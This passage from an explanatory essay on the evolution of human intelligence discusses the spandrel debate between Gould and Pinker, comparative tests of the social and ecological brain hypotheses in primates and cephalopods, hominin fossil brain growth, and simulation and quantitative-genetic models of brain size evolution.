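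Improvisation is much more puzzling. Selection builds a mechanism by favouring it repeatedly in similar circumstances, but a new problem has not come up before. Something more general must recur, such as the advantage of combining facts that happen to be true here and now. Cosmides and Tooby propose that human beings acquired the ability to improvise by accumulating many specialised systems, along with a "scope syntax" that keeps track of where each piece of information applies. For example, a hunter may need to know that a ford is safe this week without concluding that rivers are always safe.

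If neuroscientists found machinery whose only evident role was to manage temporary information in this way, it would be specialised for improvisation as the retina is for sight. The evidence for the specialised systems is mixed. Cosmides and Tooby had earlier proposed hundreds or thousands of them, each sealed off from the others, a view known as massive modularity. According to *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013), the brain is divided into functional parts to an intermediate degree, and neuroscience has not revealed vast numbers of sealed, hardwired modules. This weakens the most extreme version of massive modularity more than it weakens the distinction between dedicated and improvisational intelligence.

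### The cognitive niche

A niche is how a species gets what it needs from its surroundings. *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* describes the "cognitive niche", the idea that humans cope with a wider range of environments than other animals mainly by thinking. On this account, improvisational intelligence spread because the benefits of the many solutions it produced outweighed the demands of maintaining it.

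In 2010, Pinker used the cognitive niche to answer Wallace. First, he argued, reasoning about cause and effect was useful to foragers every day. Plants and animals evolve defences such as poisons, shells and speed over many generations, but people can overcome them within a lifetime by inventing snares, soaking bitter seeds or driving a herd over a cliff. Language multiplies the benefit, because a hunter can explain a trick to an ally and still use it himself. Second, people can apply ideas that evolved for objects, places and other people to abstract subjects, as when we say that prices rise or that one argument is stronger than another. On this view, mathematical ability did not have to be selected for separately, because it recombines abilities that had already evolved for other uses.

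The first part is essentially Darwin's list of inventions with an explanation of why they gave people an advantage. It explains persuasively why intelligence was useful once people had it, but it is less good at explaining why only one lineage developed so much of it, since snares would presumably have benefited chimpanzees too. The second part is harder to test. Everyday metaphors fit the idea that abstract thought reuses older abilities, but they could also be convenient ways of talking about thoughts that people have by other means.

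### Spandrels and the factory computer

In a 1979 paper, the evolutionary biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed the word "spandrel" from architecture. A spandrel is the tapering triangular space between neighbouring rounded arches that support a dome. The arches create these spaces automatically, and the artists at St Mark's in Venice used them for mosaics. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces for them.

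Gould and Lewontin accused many biologists of making the visitor's mistake. These biologists, they argued, divided an organism into separate traits, thought of a use for each and, if one explanation failed, thought of another instead of considering that the trait might have no function of its own. Gould later wrote in The New York Review of Books that the term was meant to expose a common error, inferring from a trait's present usefulness that it originated as an adaptation. The underlying idea goes back to Darwin, who wrote of "correlations of growth" and came to think it probable that every species has structures that never served it. He also suggested that self-consciousness and the ability to form general concepts, if they were peculiar to humans, might well be incidental results of other advanced faculties.

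In an essay of June 1997, Gould extended the argument to most of what the human mind does. *Did human language evolve as a spandrel?*, by the anthropologist Hawks, quotes his analogy. Gould imagines buying a small computer for his factory to keep accounts and issue pay cheques. The same machine can also analyse his data on land snails or play an unbeatable game of noughts and crosses. Gould argued that selection similarly made the human brain big for a few reasons, and that most of its abilities came as side effects. He concluded that these side effects, or spandrels, far outnumber the adaptations.

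Hawks objects that someone designed the computer to do all those other things, so its versatility is no accident. Counting by-products is also a problem, because the human hand can play thousands of tunes on the piano and each could be counted as a separate by-product. The total would not measure how far selection shaped the hand.

### What Pinker and Gould agreed on

Pinker's letter of October 1997 responded to Gould's essays, and Gould replied in the same issue. The tone was hostile, but the two men agreed on several points. Both accepted that natural selection is the only known cause of complex design that works well, and that it can put a spandrel to use. Most snail shells, for example, have a space around the central axis only because the shell is a coiled tube, and in a few species selection has turned this space into a chamber for eggs. Both also treated some human activities as by-products.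 Gould's example was reading, and Pinker wrote that most evolutionary psychologists would add art, music, religion and science. Gould also thought that consciousness had evolved for reasons that were "almost surely adaptive".

Pinker and Gould disagreed about what follows from complexity. Pinker treated "complex design" and "adaptive design" as the same thing, and Gould objected that a complex structure can have important parts that were not selected for. His example was the knowledge that we will die. It is hard to believe that consciousness evolved to teach us this, but anyone with enough foresight will work it out, and the knowledge may then have inspired religion. Gould is right that complexity alone does not show adaptation, but most of Pinker's examples were abilities such as seeing depth and grasping, which are complex and also plainly do a job.

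Pinker's best objection was that Gould's account was circular. People can put by-products to new uses, such as resting spectacles on their noses, because they are clever. A theory of how humans became clever cannot take that cleverness for granted. Gould could reply that selection built a modest general intelligence and that people then found new uses for it, but he would be conceding that the general capacity is an adaptation.

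Gould and Pinker also disagreed about whether a big brain or mental abilities came first. Gould thought that selection had made the brain big and that many mental abilities followed. Pinker thought that selection had favoured the abilities, and that the brain grew because more computation needs more tissue. The design of a living brain doesn't show who was right.

### Williams's suggestion about children

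George Williams, whose historical definition of adaptation this subject relies on, offered a different by-product explanation in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). He suggested that adult intellect may be a side effect of selection for small children's ability to understand spoken instructions.

Some dangers kill on the first encounter, so children can't learn to avoid them from experience. A two-year-old who understands "don't touch the snake" is safer than one who won't understand it until age four. Suppose that selection strongly favoured early understanding, and that the developmental changes that produced it also gave adults more powerful brains. Adults could then reason in ways that had never improved anyone's survival. Adult intellect would be, in the terms of Lande's equation, a correlated response to direct selection on toddlers' understanding.

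The suggestion shows how a trait can be impressive in adults even if selection favoured it for its use in infancy. One difficulty is that a warning helps only if an adult has noticed the danger and can put it into words, so selection on children could work this way only if adults were already fairly intelligent. The suggestion may therefore explain how intelligence increased better than how it began. Another difficulty is that if a large brain were useful only in childhood, adults whose brains were smaller or used less energy would have had an advantage, unless development ruled that out. Darwin's list of traps, boats and cooked roots makes it hard to believe that intelligence had no benefits for adults.

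### Reading, mathematics and grammar

Reading is the clearest by-product of the three. The oldest known writing is about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read. Even an allele with a steady 1 per cent advantage takes several times that long to spread, so selection has had far too little time to build an organ for reading. Yet a fluent reader's skill is intricate and well suited to its task, and takes years of effort to acquire. Someone who didn't know the history of writing might well take it for an adaptation.

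The fit comes from learning and teaching. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* defends a general account of this kind, in which people build stable, information-rich surroundings that help new mental abilities develop. The account requires only small initial changes to an ape's attention, working memory, self-control and tolerance of others. Teachers and inventors of scripts have also improved reading by trial and error, much as selection improves a wing, so good design can have more than one source.

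Wallace used mathematics as an example, and an experiment with chimpanzees bears on it. *The Evolution of Intelligence* describes a task in which an animal chooses between two sets of sweets and receives the set it did not choose, so it must pick the smaller set to get the larger one. Chimpanzees that had learned number symbols could do this when symbols stood for the amounts, but they failed when they could see the food. Wild chimpanzees have no numerals, so these animals were using an ability that their ancestors had never exercised in that form. By Wallace's reasoning, a higher intelligence would also have had to prepare chimpanzees for numerals. It is simpler to suppose that a brain shaped for one set of problems can often, with training, handle others.

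Grammar is harder to classify than writing because it is much older and nearly all children acquire it without lessons. As Hawks reports the debate, the linguist Noam Chomsky held that children are born with rules covering every possible human language, and that hearing one language eliminates the rules it does not use. Chomsky did not see how selection could have favoured rules that go unused and so have no effect on the child. He inferred that the rules had evolved for another purpose or had emerged from a complex brain. Pinker accepted the inborn rules but argued that selection could still have favoured them for communication. This is reasonable because selection often favours traits that appear only in some conditions. For example, skin that thickens with rubbing makes no difference to a person who never does rough work, but the trait can spread because it protects people who do.

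If grammar is a by-product, there should be some older ability that resembles it. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran has proposed that this ability is toolmaking. Fixing an axe head to a handle makes a unit out of parts, much as a phrase makes a unit out of words. Hawks finds this implausible because chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys also use tools in several steps, and because a child hears speech hundreds or thousands of times more often than it sees anyone make a tool. He thinks instead that selection favoured brains that could learn without rules specified in advance, which would make much of our language ability a spandrel in Gould's broad sense.

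Researchers also disagree about how suddenly language arose. *Modeling Coevolution between Language and Memory Capacity during Language Origin* contrasts accounts in which it came from a drastic mutation or a uniquely human mechanism with accounts in which it developed gradually from abilities we share with other animals. Pinker's argument from complexity favours the gradual accounts, since one mutation is unlikely to produce many well-matched parts. But some of the match between grammar and the brain may have come from changes in languages. Chauncey Wright noted in 1870 that people choose among competing words and dialects in a process much like natural selection. Constructions that children find hard to learn will tend to disappear, and those that survive will suit children's brains even if the brains have not changed.

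### The capacity and its uses

Much of the argument since Wallace has confused the claim that the general capacity to learn, reason and solve new problems is an adaptation with the claim that some particular use of it, such as algebra, is an adaptation. The first claim can be true while the second is false, as is probably the case for reading and higher mathematics. Wallace was right that selection did not favour geometry among people who did none, but that does not rule out selection having produced a brain able to learn it. Gould's long list of by-products is likewise little evidence against the general capacity being an adaptation, because it consists mostly of particular uses.

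The general capacity could also be a by-product, as it would be on Williams's account. A trait's complexity and fit are decent evidence that selection acted on it at some stage, but poor evidence of when it did so or which of the trait's effects it favored. Even the easy conclusion that reading is a by-product depends on archaeology. Gould complained that claims about our ancestors' environment are usually untestable, but Pinker pointed out that Gould relied on such a claim when he called reading a spandrel. The lack of an obvious use is also weak evidence against selection, since Darwin found several uses for a large brain in a forager's life where Wallace could see none.

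The greatest difficulty with intelligence is that the same capacity suits several jobs. Memory, foresight and quick learning all help an animal find scattered food, manage allies and impress a mate, so a brain built for one of these jobs might look much like a brain built for another. To tell which job a brain was built for, biologists need to know which species evolved large brains, when, and how they lived.

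## Comparisons between species and the fossil record

A mouse lemur's brain weighs less than 2 grams, a chimpanzee's up to 450 and a human's about 1,350. All three species descend from an ancestor that lived about 73 million years ago, so these differences have evolved since then. To explain them, biologists look for what the large-brained species have in common.

### How the comparative method works

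Researchers collect brain sizes or test scores from many species and check whether these measures correlate with diet, group size or some other part of how each species lives. They have to allow for body size, because larger bodies need larger brains to run them. Among primates, body size alone accounts for more than 90 per cent of the differences in brain size between species, according to *Whatever you want* (Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind, 2019). The hypotheses about intelligence therefore concern less than 10 per cent of those differences.

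Researchers also have to allow for shared ancestry. Suppose six species of leaf-eating monkey have small brains, six fruit-eating species have large ones, and each set of six descends from a single ancestor. Diet and brain size may have diverged only once, between the two ancestors, whose descendants then inherited both, but a simple correlation would count twelve independent cases in which diet and brain size match. Researchers usually correct for this with a regression in which the expected resemblance between species is proportional to the evolutionary history they share. This gives the twelve species little more weight than two, and far more weight to cases where diet and brain size changed together on many separate branches. One analysis without this correction put the human brain at only 10 per cent above the expected weight for a primate of our size, a result that *Quantitative uniqueness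 of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* treats as possibly misleading.

### Social, ecological, cultural and sexual explanations

Robin Dunbar, a psychologist at Oxford, is the main proponent of the social brain hypothesis. Primates protect themselves from predators by living in groups, but members of a large group must compete for food, watch rivals and keep allies. Dunbar argues that holding such a group together takes a lot of brain power, so selection favoured larger brains in species that needed larger groups. He predicts that species that live in bigger groups will have a bigger neocortex, a part of the mammalian brain involved in learning, memory and processing information.

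*Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* credits the ecological hypothesis to Katharine Milton, an anthropologist who compared spider monkeys, which eat mostly fruit, with leaf-eating howler monkeys. Leaves are easy to find, whereas fruit ripens in scattered places and often has a tough skin. A fruit-eater therefore eats better if it can remember where to look and work out how to get at the food. The hypothesis predicts that fruit-eaters will have larger brains than leaf-eaters of the same body size. But fruit is also a richer food than leaves, so the same correlation would appear if fruit merely supplied the energy for a brain that was useful for something else.

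Michael Muthukrishna's cultural brain hypothesis treats the brain as a store of useful knowledge. As Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, it assumes that larger brains place a greater burden on an animal but hold more knowledge, and that knowledge helps the animal survive or breed. Animals can work things out alone or copy others, and copying is the quicker way to learn if they do it accurately. Among species that rely on copying, the hypothesis predicts that those with larger brains will do more social learning and have a longer youth in which to do it.

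The psychologist Geoffrey Miller is the best-known advocate of the view that human intelligence evolved through sexual selection, which acts through competition for mates and mate choice. He argues that our ancestors preferred partners who were witty, articulate and inventive, partly because a capable brain is hard to fake. If sexual selection also drives brain size in other species, relative brain size should differ between species with strong competition for mates and those with weak competition.

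### What the comparisons have found

Dunbar's 1992 test covered 38 primate genera. Those that lived in larger groups had more neocortex relative to the rest of the brain, while the share of fruit in the diet made no difference. He extended the trend to the human neocortex and estimated a natural group size of about 150, now called Dunbar's number.

The strongest challenge to the social brain hypothesis began when Alex DeCasien, then a student, was puzzled by two studies of primate mating systems. As DeCasien recounts in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, one study found the largest brains in monogamous primates and the other found them in species where both sexes have several mates, yet both sets of researchers claimed support for the hypothesis. The samples were small, at 31 and 45 species, and contained different animals. For *Primate brain size is predicted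 by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) therefore assembled a sample of more than 140 species, excluding humans. KPBS (2017) reported that fruit-eaters had 25 per cent more brain tissue than leaf-eaters after corrections for body size and relatedness. Neither mating system nor group size explained the differences in brain size.

Wartel and colleagues suspected that such results depended on which variables a researcher included. They tested every combination of six possible predictors across 40 species, which makes 63 models (2⁶ − 1), once for the whole brain and once for the neocortex. All the models allowed for body weight. Each predictor appeared in 32 of the 63 models, and the table gives the number of those 32 in which it had a statistically significant effect, for five of the six predictors.

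| Predictor | Whole brain | Neocortex |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fruit in diet | 26 | 0 |
| Number of females in group | 4 | 32 |
| Lifespan | 26 | 6 |
| Age at female maturity | 2 | 11 |
| Rate of innovation | 0 | 0 |

Eating fruit predicted whole-brain size, and group size predicted neocortex size. In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) combined 44 published analyses and found a similar split. Neocortex size correlated with social life, and brain size relative to the body correlated with diet and life history. Dunbar and DeCasien measured different things, so both could be right.

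The results also depend on the choice of data. When Wartel and colleagues repeated DeCasien's analysis with updated figures for diet and group size, the effect of fruit was no longer significant. When they kept her figures but used other brain measurements, group size became significant. Their estimate of Dunbar's number was 22, but its 95 per cent prediction interval ran from almost zero to more than 300 million, too wide for the number to be useful as an estimate of human group size. They concluded that the evidence did not justify favouring any one hypothesis.

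Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, tried to correct the usual regression's assumption that brains adapt instantly to a new way of life. Their model estimates how long adaptation takes. In monkeys of the Americas, brain size covered half the distance to its new optimum in about 1.3 million years, but across primates as a whole it changed far more slowly. In 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together explained 31 per cent of the variation left over after body size. A switch to eating leaves went with smaller brains, and a switch to more complex mating systems generally went with larger ones. Group size itself had a slight negative effect. These results give some support to the idea that social life affects brain size, but not to group size, the measure of social life that Dunbar used.

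The social hypothesis has less support outside the primates. *Why big brains?* compares primates with carnivores and reports that brain size is linked to ecology in both groups, but to social life only in primates. Basava and colleagues cite work on African mole-rats and on reptiles in which the solitary species had larger brains. Tests of behaviour also point towards ecology. In one study, 567 animals from 36 species took two tests of self-control, one of which required them to reach around a transparent cylinder for food instead of grabbing straight at it. Species with more varied diets did better, whatever the size of their groups. But among individual pheasants, those that did badly on such tasks had wider diets, so a pattern found across species need not hold within a single species.

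Sexual selection has the least support of the four explanations. Studies of primate mating systems have conflicting results, and an analysis of bats found larger brains in species with monogamous females, where competition between males should be weaker. But Miller's claim is about wit and language, so comparisons with species that have neither can hardly test it.

Muthukrishna's model reproduces the known correlations between primates' brain size, social learning and length of youth, and is also consistent with data on whales and dolphins. Reproducing known correlations is fairly weak evidence. But the model also produced an unexpected result about animals that learn alone, which researchers could test using octopuses.

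### Intelligence in apes, crows and octopuses

Apes live long, social lives in which they use tools, solve new problems and learn from one another. New Caledonian crows shape twigs into hooks and use them to pull insects out of wood. The crows' ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago, and their brains lack the layered neocortex of mammals. Octopuses use tools, find their way around and sometimes appear to play, though their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived over 500 million years ago. Most other molluscs, such as clams and snails, have much simpler nervous systems, so octopuses almost certainly evolved their abilities independently.

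Octopuses are a problem for any hypothesis that intelligence evolves only in social animals. Most live alone and die after breeding once, so their young have no parent to copy. Many cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, also eat their own kind. Muthukrishna's model predicts that, in animals that learn on their own, brain size will increase with the richness of the habitat and have little or no link with social life. Basava and colleagues, who include Muthukrishna, registered that prediction in advance and tested it on 79 cephalopod species. Species living on or near the seabed, where food is richer and more varied, had larger brains than those of the open water, and the effect was about two thirds as strong as that of body size. Gregarious species did not have larger brains than solitary ones.

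The result fits the prediction, but the researchers had complete data only for habitat, depth and sociality, even after reading 3,933 papers. Living on the seabed might also favour large brains either because animals face harder problems there or because they find more food. The researchers do not claim to have shown a cause.

Even so, separate origins are good evidence that advanced cognition can be advantageous. An accident of development might enlarge the brain as a by-product in one lineage, but the same accident is unlikely in bodies as different as those of an ape, a crow and an octopus. Leadbeater and Thornton attribute to Barton and Barrett the objection that animals which behave alike may be using quite different senses and brains, so that "the same" ability exists only in a human scheme of classification. This is a good reason not to call an octopus's memory and an ape's the same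 trait. It does less to weaken the argument about usefulness, since similar behaviour produced by different machinery suggests that the behaviour is useful. A bigger weakness is that people notice the clever lineages and forget the far more numerous ones that did well without large brains, which matters for any estimate of how likely intelligence is to evolve on other planets. The benefit also need not be the same each time, so living in groups may have mattered for apes even though octopuses became intelligent without it.

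### The energy cost of a human brain

The brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but accounts for about 20 per cent of the energy the body uses at rest. Grabowski and colleagues cite figures of about 52 per cent for infants and a peak of about 66 per cent in childhood, when the body also needs energy to grow.

A slightly smaller brain would have freed some of that energy for growth, fighting disease or feeding a baby, so large brains probably brought some benefit that outweighed their energy use. The amount of energy used does not show what that benefit was, because it would be the same whether the brain helped with finding tubers, managing allies or winning mates. It also does not rule out a linked benefit such as higher fertility.

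Leaf-eating monkeys show how hard it is to infer the benefit of a large brain from its cost. Digesting leaves requires a large gut, which also uses energy. Leaf-eaters have smaller brains, perhaps because digestion left less energy for a brain, or because animals surrounded by food had less to gain from a large one. Grabowski and colleagues consider both explanations, and their data fit either. The leaf-eaters do suggest that relative brain size can fall when costs or benefits change, so primates that evolve large brains can probably lose them again.

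### Brain growth within hominin species

Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line, about 7 million years ago. Their brains roughly tripled in size between the australopiths, small-brained apes that walked upright, and modern humans. The increase could have come from new species that started out with larger brains and outlasted older ones, or from brains growing within each species over the time it existed. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) aimed to distinguish between these possibilities in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*.

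The researchers collected 285 measurements of the space inside hominin skulls and 431 estimates of body mass. They split each skull's date into two numbers, the average date for its species and the skull's difference from that average. For example, if a species' skulls are on average a million years old, a skull from 800,000 years ago is 200,000 years later than the average. With both numbers in a regression, the researchers can test separately whether later species had larger brains and whether later members of the same species did. They split body mass in the same way.

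Much about these fossils is uncertain, including their ages, how the species were related and sometimes which species a skull belongs to. Püschel and colleagues therefore built 1,000 possible family trees and 1,000 versions of the data, drawing each uncertain value at random from its plausible range. They counted an effect as real only if it was statistically significant in at least 95 per cent of the runs.

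Within a species, later members had larger brains than earlier ones. After accounting for this growth and for body mass, later species did not have larger brains than earlier species. Heavier species had larger brains, but heavier individuals within a species did not. Brain size also did not depend on how many times a lineage had split into new species, which counts against the older view that brains grew in short bursts as species formed and then stayed the same size. Brain size increased faster over time within later species, such as *Homo heidelbergensis* and our own, than within the early australopiths, and it increased fastest in Neanderthals.

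The weakest part of the data is body mass. For 184 of the 285 skulls, there is no mass estimate for the same individual, so the researchers drew a random value from the range known for its species. Random values would tend to hide any link between body and brain size within a species, and some of the brain growth could then reflect growing bodies. However, the link is also weak within living primate species, and the results held when the researchers estimated the missing values by another method. The results also held when they merged species that some experts regard as one, such as *Homo ergaster* and *Homo erectus*, which matters because growth within a species depends on where the species begins and ends.

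Püschel and colleagues interpret the pattern as selection for larger brains that varied in strength between species and periods. They add that the acceleration is consistent with a feedback in which larger brains made social life, culture, technology or language more complex, which in turn favoured still larger brains, but their model includes none of those factors. Selection for intelligence would produce steady growth in brain size within populations, but so could selection on a genetically linked trait.

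### Why a correlation cannot show selection

A correlation between brain size and group size can have several explanations. The usual one is that life in large groups selected for larger brains. Alternatively, brains that grew for some other reason, such as finding fruit, might let animals keep track of more companions and so live in larger groups. Rich food could also account for the correlation by feeding both bigger brains and bigger groups. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles similarly point out that a large brain may allow a species to survive in changeable climates, rather than having evolved because of them.

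Some researchers try to work out the direction of causation with path analysis, which checks how well different causal arrangements fit the same correlations. Dunbar's latest defence of the social hypothesis, *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026), compares up to 31 pairs of primate species. Of the six possible causal orders among group size, brain size and body size, the only one that passed his test was that larger groups led to larger brains, which led to larger bodies. He thinks energy from fruit made this growth possible, and he argues that studies finding no effect of group size tested what limits brain size rather than what selects for it.

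Leadbeater and Thornton describe a path analysis of 50 primate species that starts instead with changes in diet quality, which led to stronger selection on genes connected with relative brain size. The two results may be compatible, but neither settles the order of events, because path analysis can compare only the causes that a researcher puts into it, and Dunbar's six orders did not include diet.

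Even if fruit explained the brain size of every other primate, human brains could have tripled in size for a reason that applied to no other species. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe humans as effectively a single data point. More skulls would date the growth more precisely, but they would still come from one small group of closely related species. Researchers can test how a different diet or smaller groups would have affected australopiths only in simulations.

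## Simulations of human brain evolution

In a simulation, a researcher can change one condition of australopith life, such as how often individuals forage with a partner, and see how brains evolve in response. Mauricio González-Forero, a biologist then at the University of St Andrews, built a simulation in which brains evolve to human size. He concluded that they reached that size without direct selection for brain size or skill, because selection in his model acts directly only on fertility.

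### How González-Forero's model works

*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) simulates a population of females who reproduce without mating. Each female's body consists of a brain, ovarian follicles (the sacs in which eggs mature) and everything else. The model includes only follicles that are close to releasing an egg.

A female's energy budget rises with her body size. She uses this energy first to maintain her existing tissues and then to grow, and energy used to grow one tissue is not available to grow the others. Each year, maintenance takes 30 megajoules per kilogram of ordinary tissue, 313 per kilogram of brain and 2,697 per kilogram of follicles. Her genes set how much effort goes into growing each tissue at each age. The model covers 47 years of her life in steps of a tenth of a year, so she has 1,410 of these genes (3 tissues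 × 470 ages).

Her budget also depends on her skill. Some of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering ways to get food, and a more skilful female extracts more energy from her surroundings. She faces four kinds of challenge:

- ecological challenges, such as foraging alone
- cooperative challenges, in which she and a partner of the same age forage together
- competition with another individual, whom she tries to outwit
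- competition between groups, in which she and a partner try to outwit another pair.

The share of each challenge stays the same throughout a female's life. González-Forero also sets how quickly the benefits of learning tail off. With strongly diminishing returns, a female soon knows nearly everything that would help her, whereas with weakly diminishing returns, further learning keeps bringing in more food. He suggests that culture could make returns diminish weakly, since skilled people can keep learning from the knowledge others have accumulated, but he does not simulate culture.

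Two assumptions connect this energy budget to natural selection: a female's chance of surviving from one age to the next is constant, so skill does not help her stay alive, and her fertility is proportional to the mass of her follicles. Mutations have tiny effects and spread one at a time. If each takes 500 generations to spread, one step of the simulation represents about 11,500 years.

### What the model reproduces

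González-Forero let a simulated population evolve to roughly australopith size, then changed its conditions. Cooperative challenges became much rarer and ecological challenges much more common, and the returns of learning went from strongly to weakly diminishing. Adult brains then evolved from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms, close to the average for women today, and bodies from about 30 to 50 kilograms. Females also began to breed later and were more fertile as adults. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles estimate that the run covered about 2.8 million years, roughly the age of the genus *Homo*.

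The mix of challenges that best fitted *Homo sapiens* was 60 per cent ecology, 30 per cent cooperation and 10 per cent competition between groups. For Neanderthals, whose brains were larger, it was 80 per cent ecology and 20 per cent cooperation. Cooperation led to smaller brains because a female who could rely on a partner's skills had less need to put energy into her own. In earlier work with the model, González-Forero and Andy Gardner found that competition could start an arms race in brain size, but that brains used too much energy for the race to produce stable, human-sized brains. These results count against the social brain hypothesis only where social life is about getting food, because the model leaves out raising a family with a mate and needing allies against predators.

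The researchers found the 60:30:10 mix by searching exhaustively for the values that brought adult brain and body sizes closest to the observed ones, so the match in adult sizes is not much of a test. The mix is not a measurement of how our ancestors spent their time. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles count 26 parameters in the model, although the groups they list add up to 28. They estimated 12 from data and adjusted seven by hand until simulated growth roughly resembled real growth, with data as a partial guide for two of the seven. Six have almost no effect on adult size, and the last three specify the mix of challenges.

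A better test is to compare the model with evidence that was not used to tune it. To produce the right brain sizes, the switch to weakly diminishing returns has to come after *Homo erectus* and before *Homo heidelbergensis*. Stone tools suggest that hominins began to accumulate culture at about that stage. In the model, larger-brained species also finish their brain growth later, at two to three years in *Homo habilis*, seven to eight in *Homo erectus* and after 12 in modern humans. Brain scans put peak brain size in living people at about age 12, but this match is weaker evidence because the researchers had tuned some of the parameters to growth.

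The model is less accurate about how species evolved their adult sizes. Simulated *Homo habilis* brains fluctuate between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before they settle, whereas the fossils range from about 500 to 800 cubic centimetres. Simulated *Homo ergaster* brains fluctuate between 750 and more than 1,000 grams. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the *ergaster* path unrealistic and the *habilis* path even more unlikely. They suspect that the cause is the abrupt change in conditions, to which the simulated bodies respond immediately and too strongly. Simulated *Homo heidelbergensis* reaches its final brain size within about 1.1 million years, about twice as fast as in the fossil record.

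The outcome also depends on the ancestor's genes. When González-Forero combined the *Homo sapiens* conditions with a different set of ancestral genes, which built smaller bodies, the brain disappeared. In this model, a challenging ecology and culture are therefore not enough to produce a human brain unless the population starts with suitable genes.

### Direct and total selection

González-Forero calculates a female's fitness only from her follicles at each age, so direct selection on brain size is zero. This follows from the assumptions about survival and fertility, without running the simulation. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles admit that the point is "perhaps trivial in hindsight". Assuming constant survival also excludes any benefit a brain might bring by helping its owner escape a predator or find water in a drought.

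Brains evolve in the model according to a relative of Lande's equation:

change in brain size at a given age = m × the sum, over all ages, of (C × S)

Here m measures the supply of mutations, S is direct selection on follicles at each age, and C is the genetic covariance between brain size and follicles at that age. If every C were zero, brain size would not evolve. In the simulation, C is negative for follicles early in life and positive for follicles later. Ten steps into the run, for example, genes for a larger brain at age 20 tend to go with fewer follicles at age 6 and more at age 30. Presumably a growing brain uses energy that could have gone into early breeding, then recovers it in adulthood by helping to bring in more food.

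Total selection includes such indirect effects because it measures how fitness changes with a trait when the traits that depend on it also change. An invented example, much simpler than González-Forero's model, shows how the two kinds of selection can differ. Suppose an animal with brain size b gathers 10 + 8b − b² units of energy, uses 2b of them on its brain and turns each remaining unit into a follicle that yields one offspring. It then has 10 + 6b − b² offspring.

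| Brain size | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring | 10 | 15 | 18 | 19 | 18 |

We measure direct selection on brains by comparing animals that have brains of different sizes but the same number of follicles. These animals have the same number of offspring, so direct selection is zero. To measure total selection, we let the number of follicles change with brain size. An animal with a brain of size 2 then has three more offspring than one with a brain of size 1, and brains evolve until they reach size 3.

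In González-Forero's model, total selection at first favours larger brains at every age. Late in the simulation it becomes slightly negative, so slightly smaller brains would have raised fitness. These smaller brains do not evolve because genes control the effort put into growth and do not set brain size directly.

### Is the simulated brain a by-product?

There is selection for larger brains, by Sober's definition, during most of the simulation, because they cause females to reproduce more successfully. A larger brain produces more skill, which brings in more food, which supports more follicles. The heart and legs of a wolf also affect reproduction indirectly. If we compared wolves that differed in either but had equal survival and fertility, direct selection on that trait would also be zero. This standard would make nearly every organ outside the reproductive system a by-product, so it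 is too broad to distinguish the brain from other organs.

The simulated brain also differs from the noise a heart makes, which has no effect on whether the animal breeds. González-Forero lists the effectiveness of skills among the model's key parameters and reports that changing one of these can greatly alter brain size or even make the brain collapse. If skills brought in no food, a large brain would only use energy that could have gone into follicles.

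González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the brain a spandrel in a different sense. They mean that it is a by-product of direct selection for something else, and they agree that it has a function. They prefer to look at direct selection because total selection mixes the effects of selection with those of development. In their model, a harder ecology changes how bodies develop but not which trait selection acts on directly. However, the traits under direct selection depend on which traits the researcher lists. In the invented example, if we left follicles off the list and wrote fitness in terms of brain size alone, direct selection would favour larger brains until they reached size 3, even though the animals and their offspring would be exactly the same.

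More importantly, the simulations show that ordinary selection for fertility can be enough to produce a human-sized brain, with no special reward for intelligence. Much of this result comes from how the body develops. González-Forero generated a million random sets of genes under the *Homo sapiens* conditions and simulated the body each would produce, without any evolution. About 4 per cent produced a body that was not entirely brain tissue at age 40, and these bodies had large brains for their size. But none reached the brain and body sizes of hominins, so selection was still necessary.

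González-Forero and Gómez-Robles also cite evidence that brains and fertility share genes. Many genes are active in both the brain and the testis, and some mutations involved in male reproduction also produce unusually large heads. If a gene enlarged the brain and separately raised fertility, the larger brain could spread as a by-product in Sober's sense, even if it was useless. In González-Forero's model, however, each tissue has its own genes, and brains and follicles are linked through the energy budget. The shared genes therefore support a different by-product explanation from the one he simulated.

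Most of the simulated brain is better described as an adaptation for getting food. The slight excess at the end of the run is a better candidate for a by-product, since it persists only because of how genes control growth.

### Grabowski's estimate of past selection

Mark Grabowski, who later led the study of primate diets and mating systems, had reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Bigger Brains Led to Bigger Bodies?* (Grabowski, 2016). He used Lande's equation in reverse to calculate how strong selection on brain size and on body size must have been to produce the differences between fossil species. This required the covariance between the two traits, which he estimated from modern humans, including twins, and from chimpanzees.

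From *Australopithecus afarensis* to early *Homo erectus*, average brain mass rose from about 462 to 775 grams, and the rest of the body from 38.6 to 50.2 kilograms. On the logarithmic scale that Grabowski used, these are increases of 0.52 and 0.26. His method is easy to follow with the simple table of variances used earlier to illustrate Lande's equation, in which both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5. Selection of 0.51 on the brain and almost none on the body accounts for both changes:

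- brain: 1 × 0.51 + 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.52
- body: 0.5 × 0.51 + 1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.26

Grabowski also estimated strong selection for larger brains and, in three of the four steps between a chimpanzee-like ancestor and modern humans, no selection for larger bodies. In the fourth, from early *Homo erectus* to *Homo heidelbergensis*, the result for body size depended on which covariances he used. He concluded that bodies grew largely because brains did, which would make body size the by-product.

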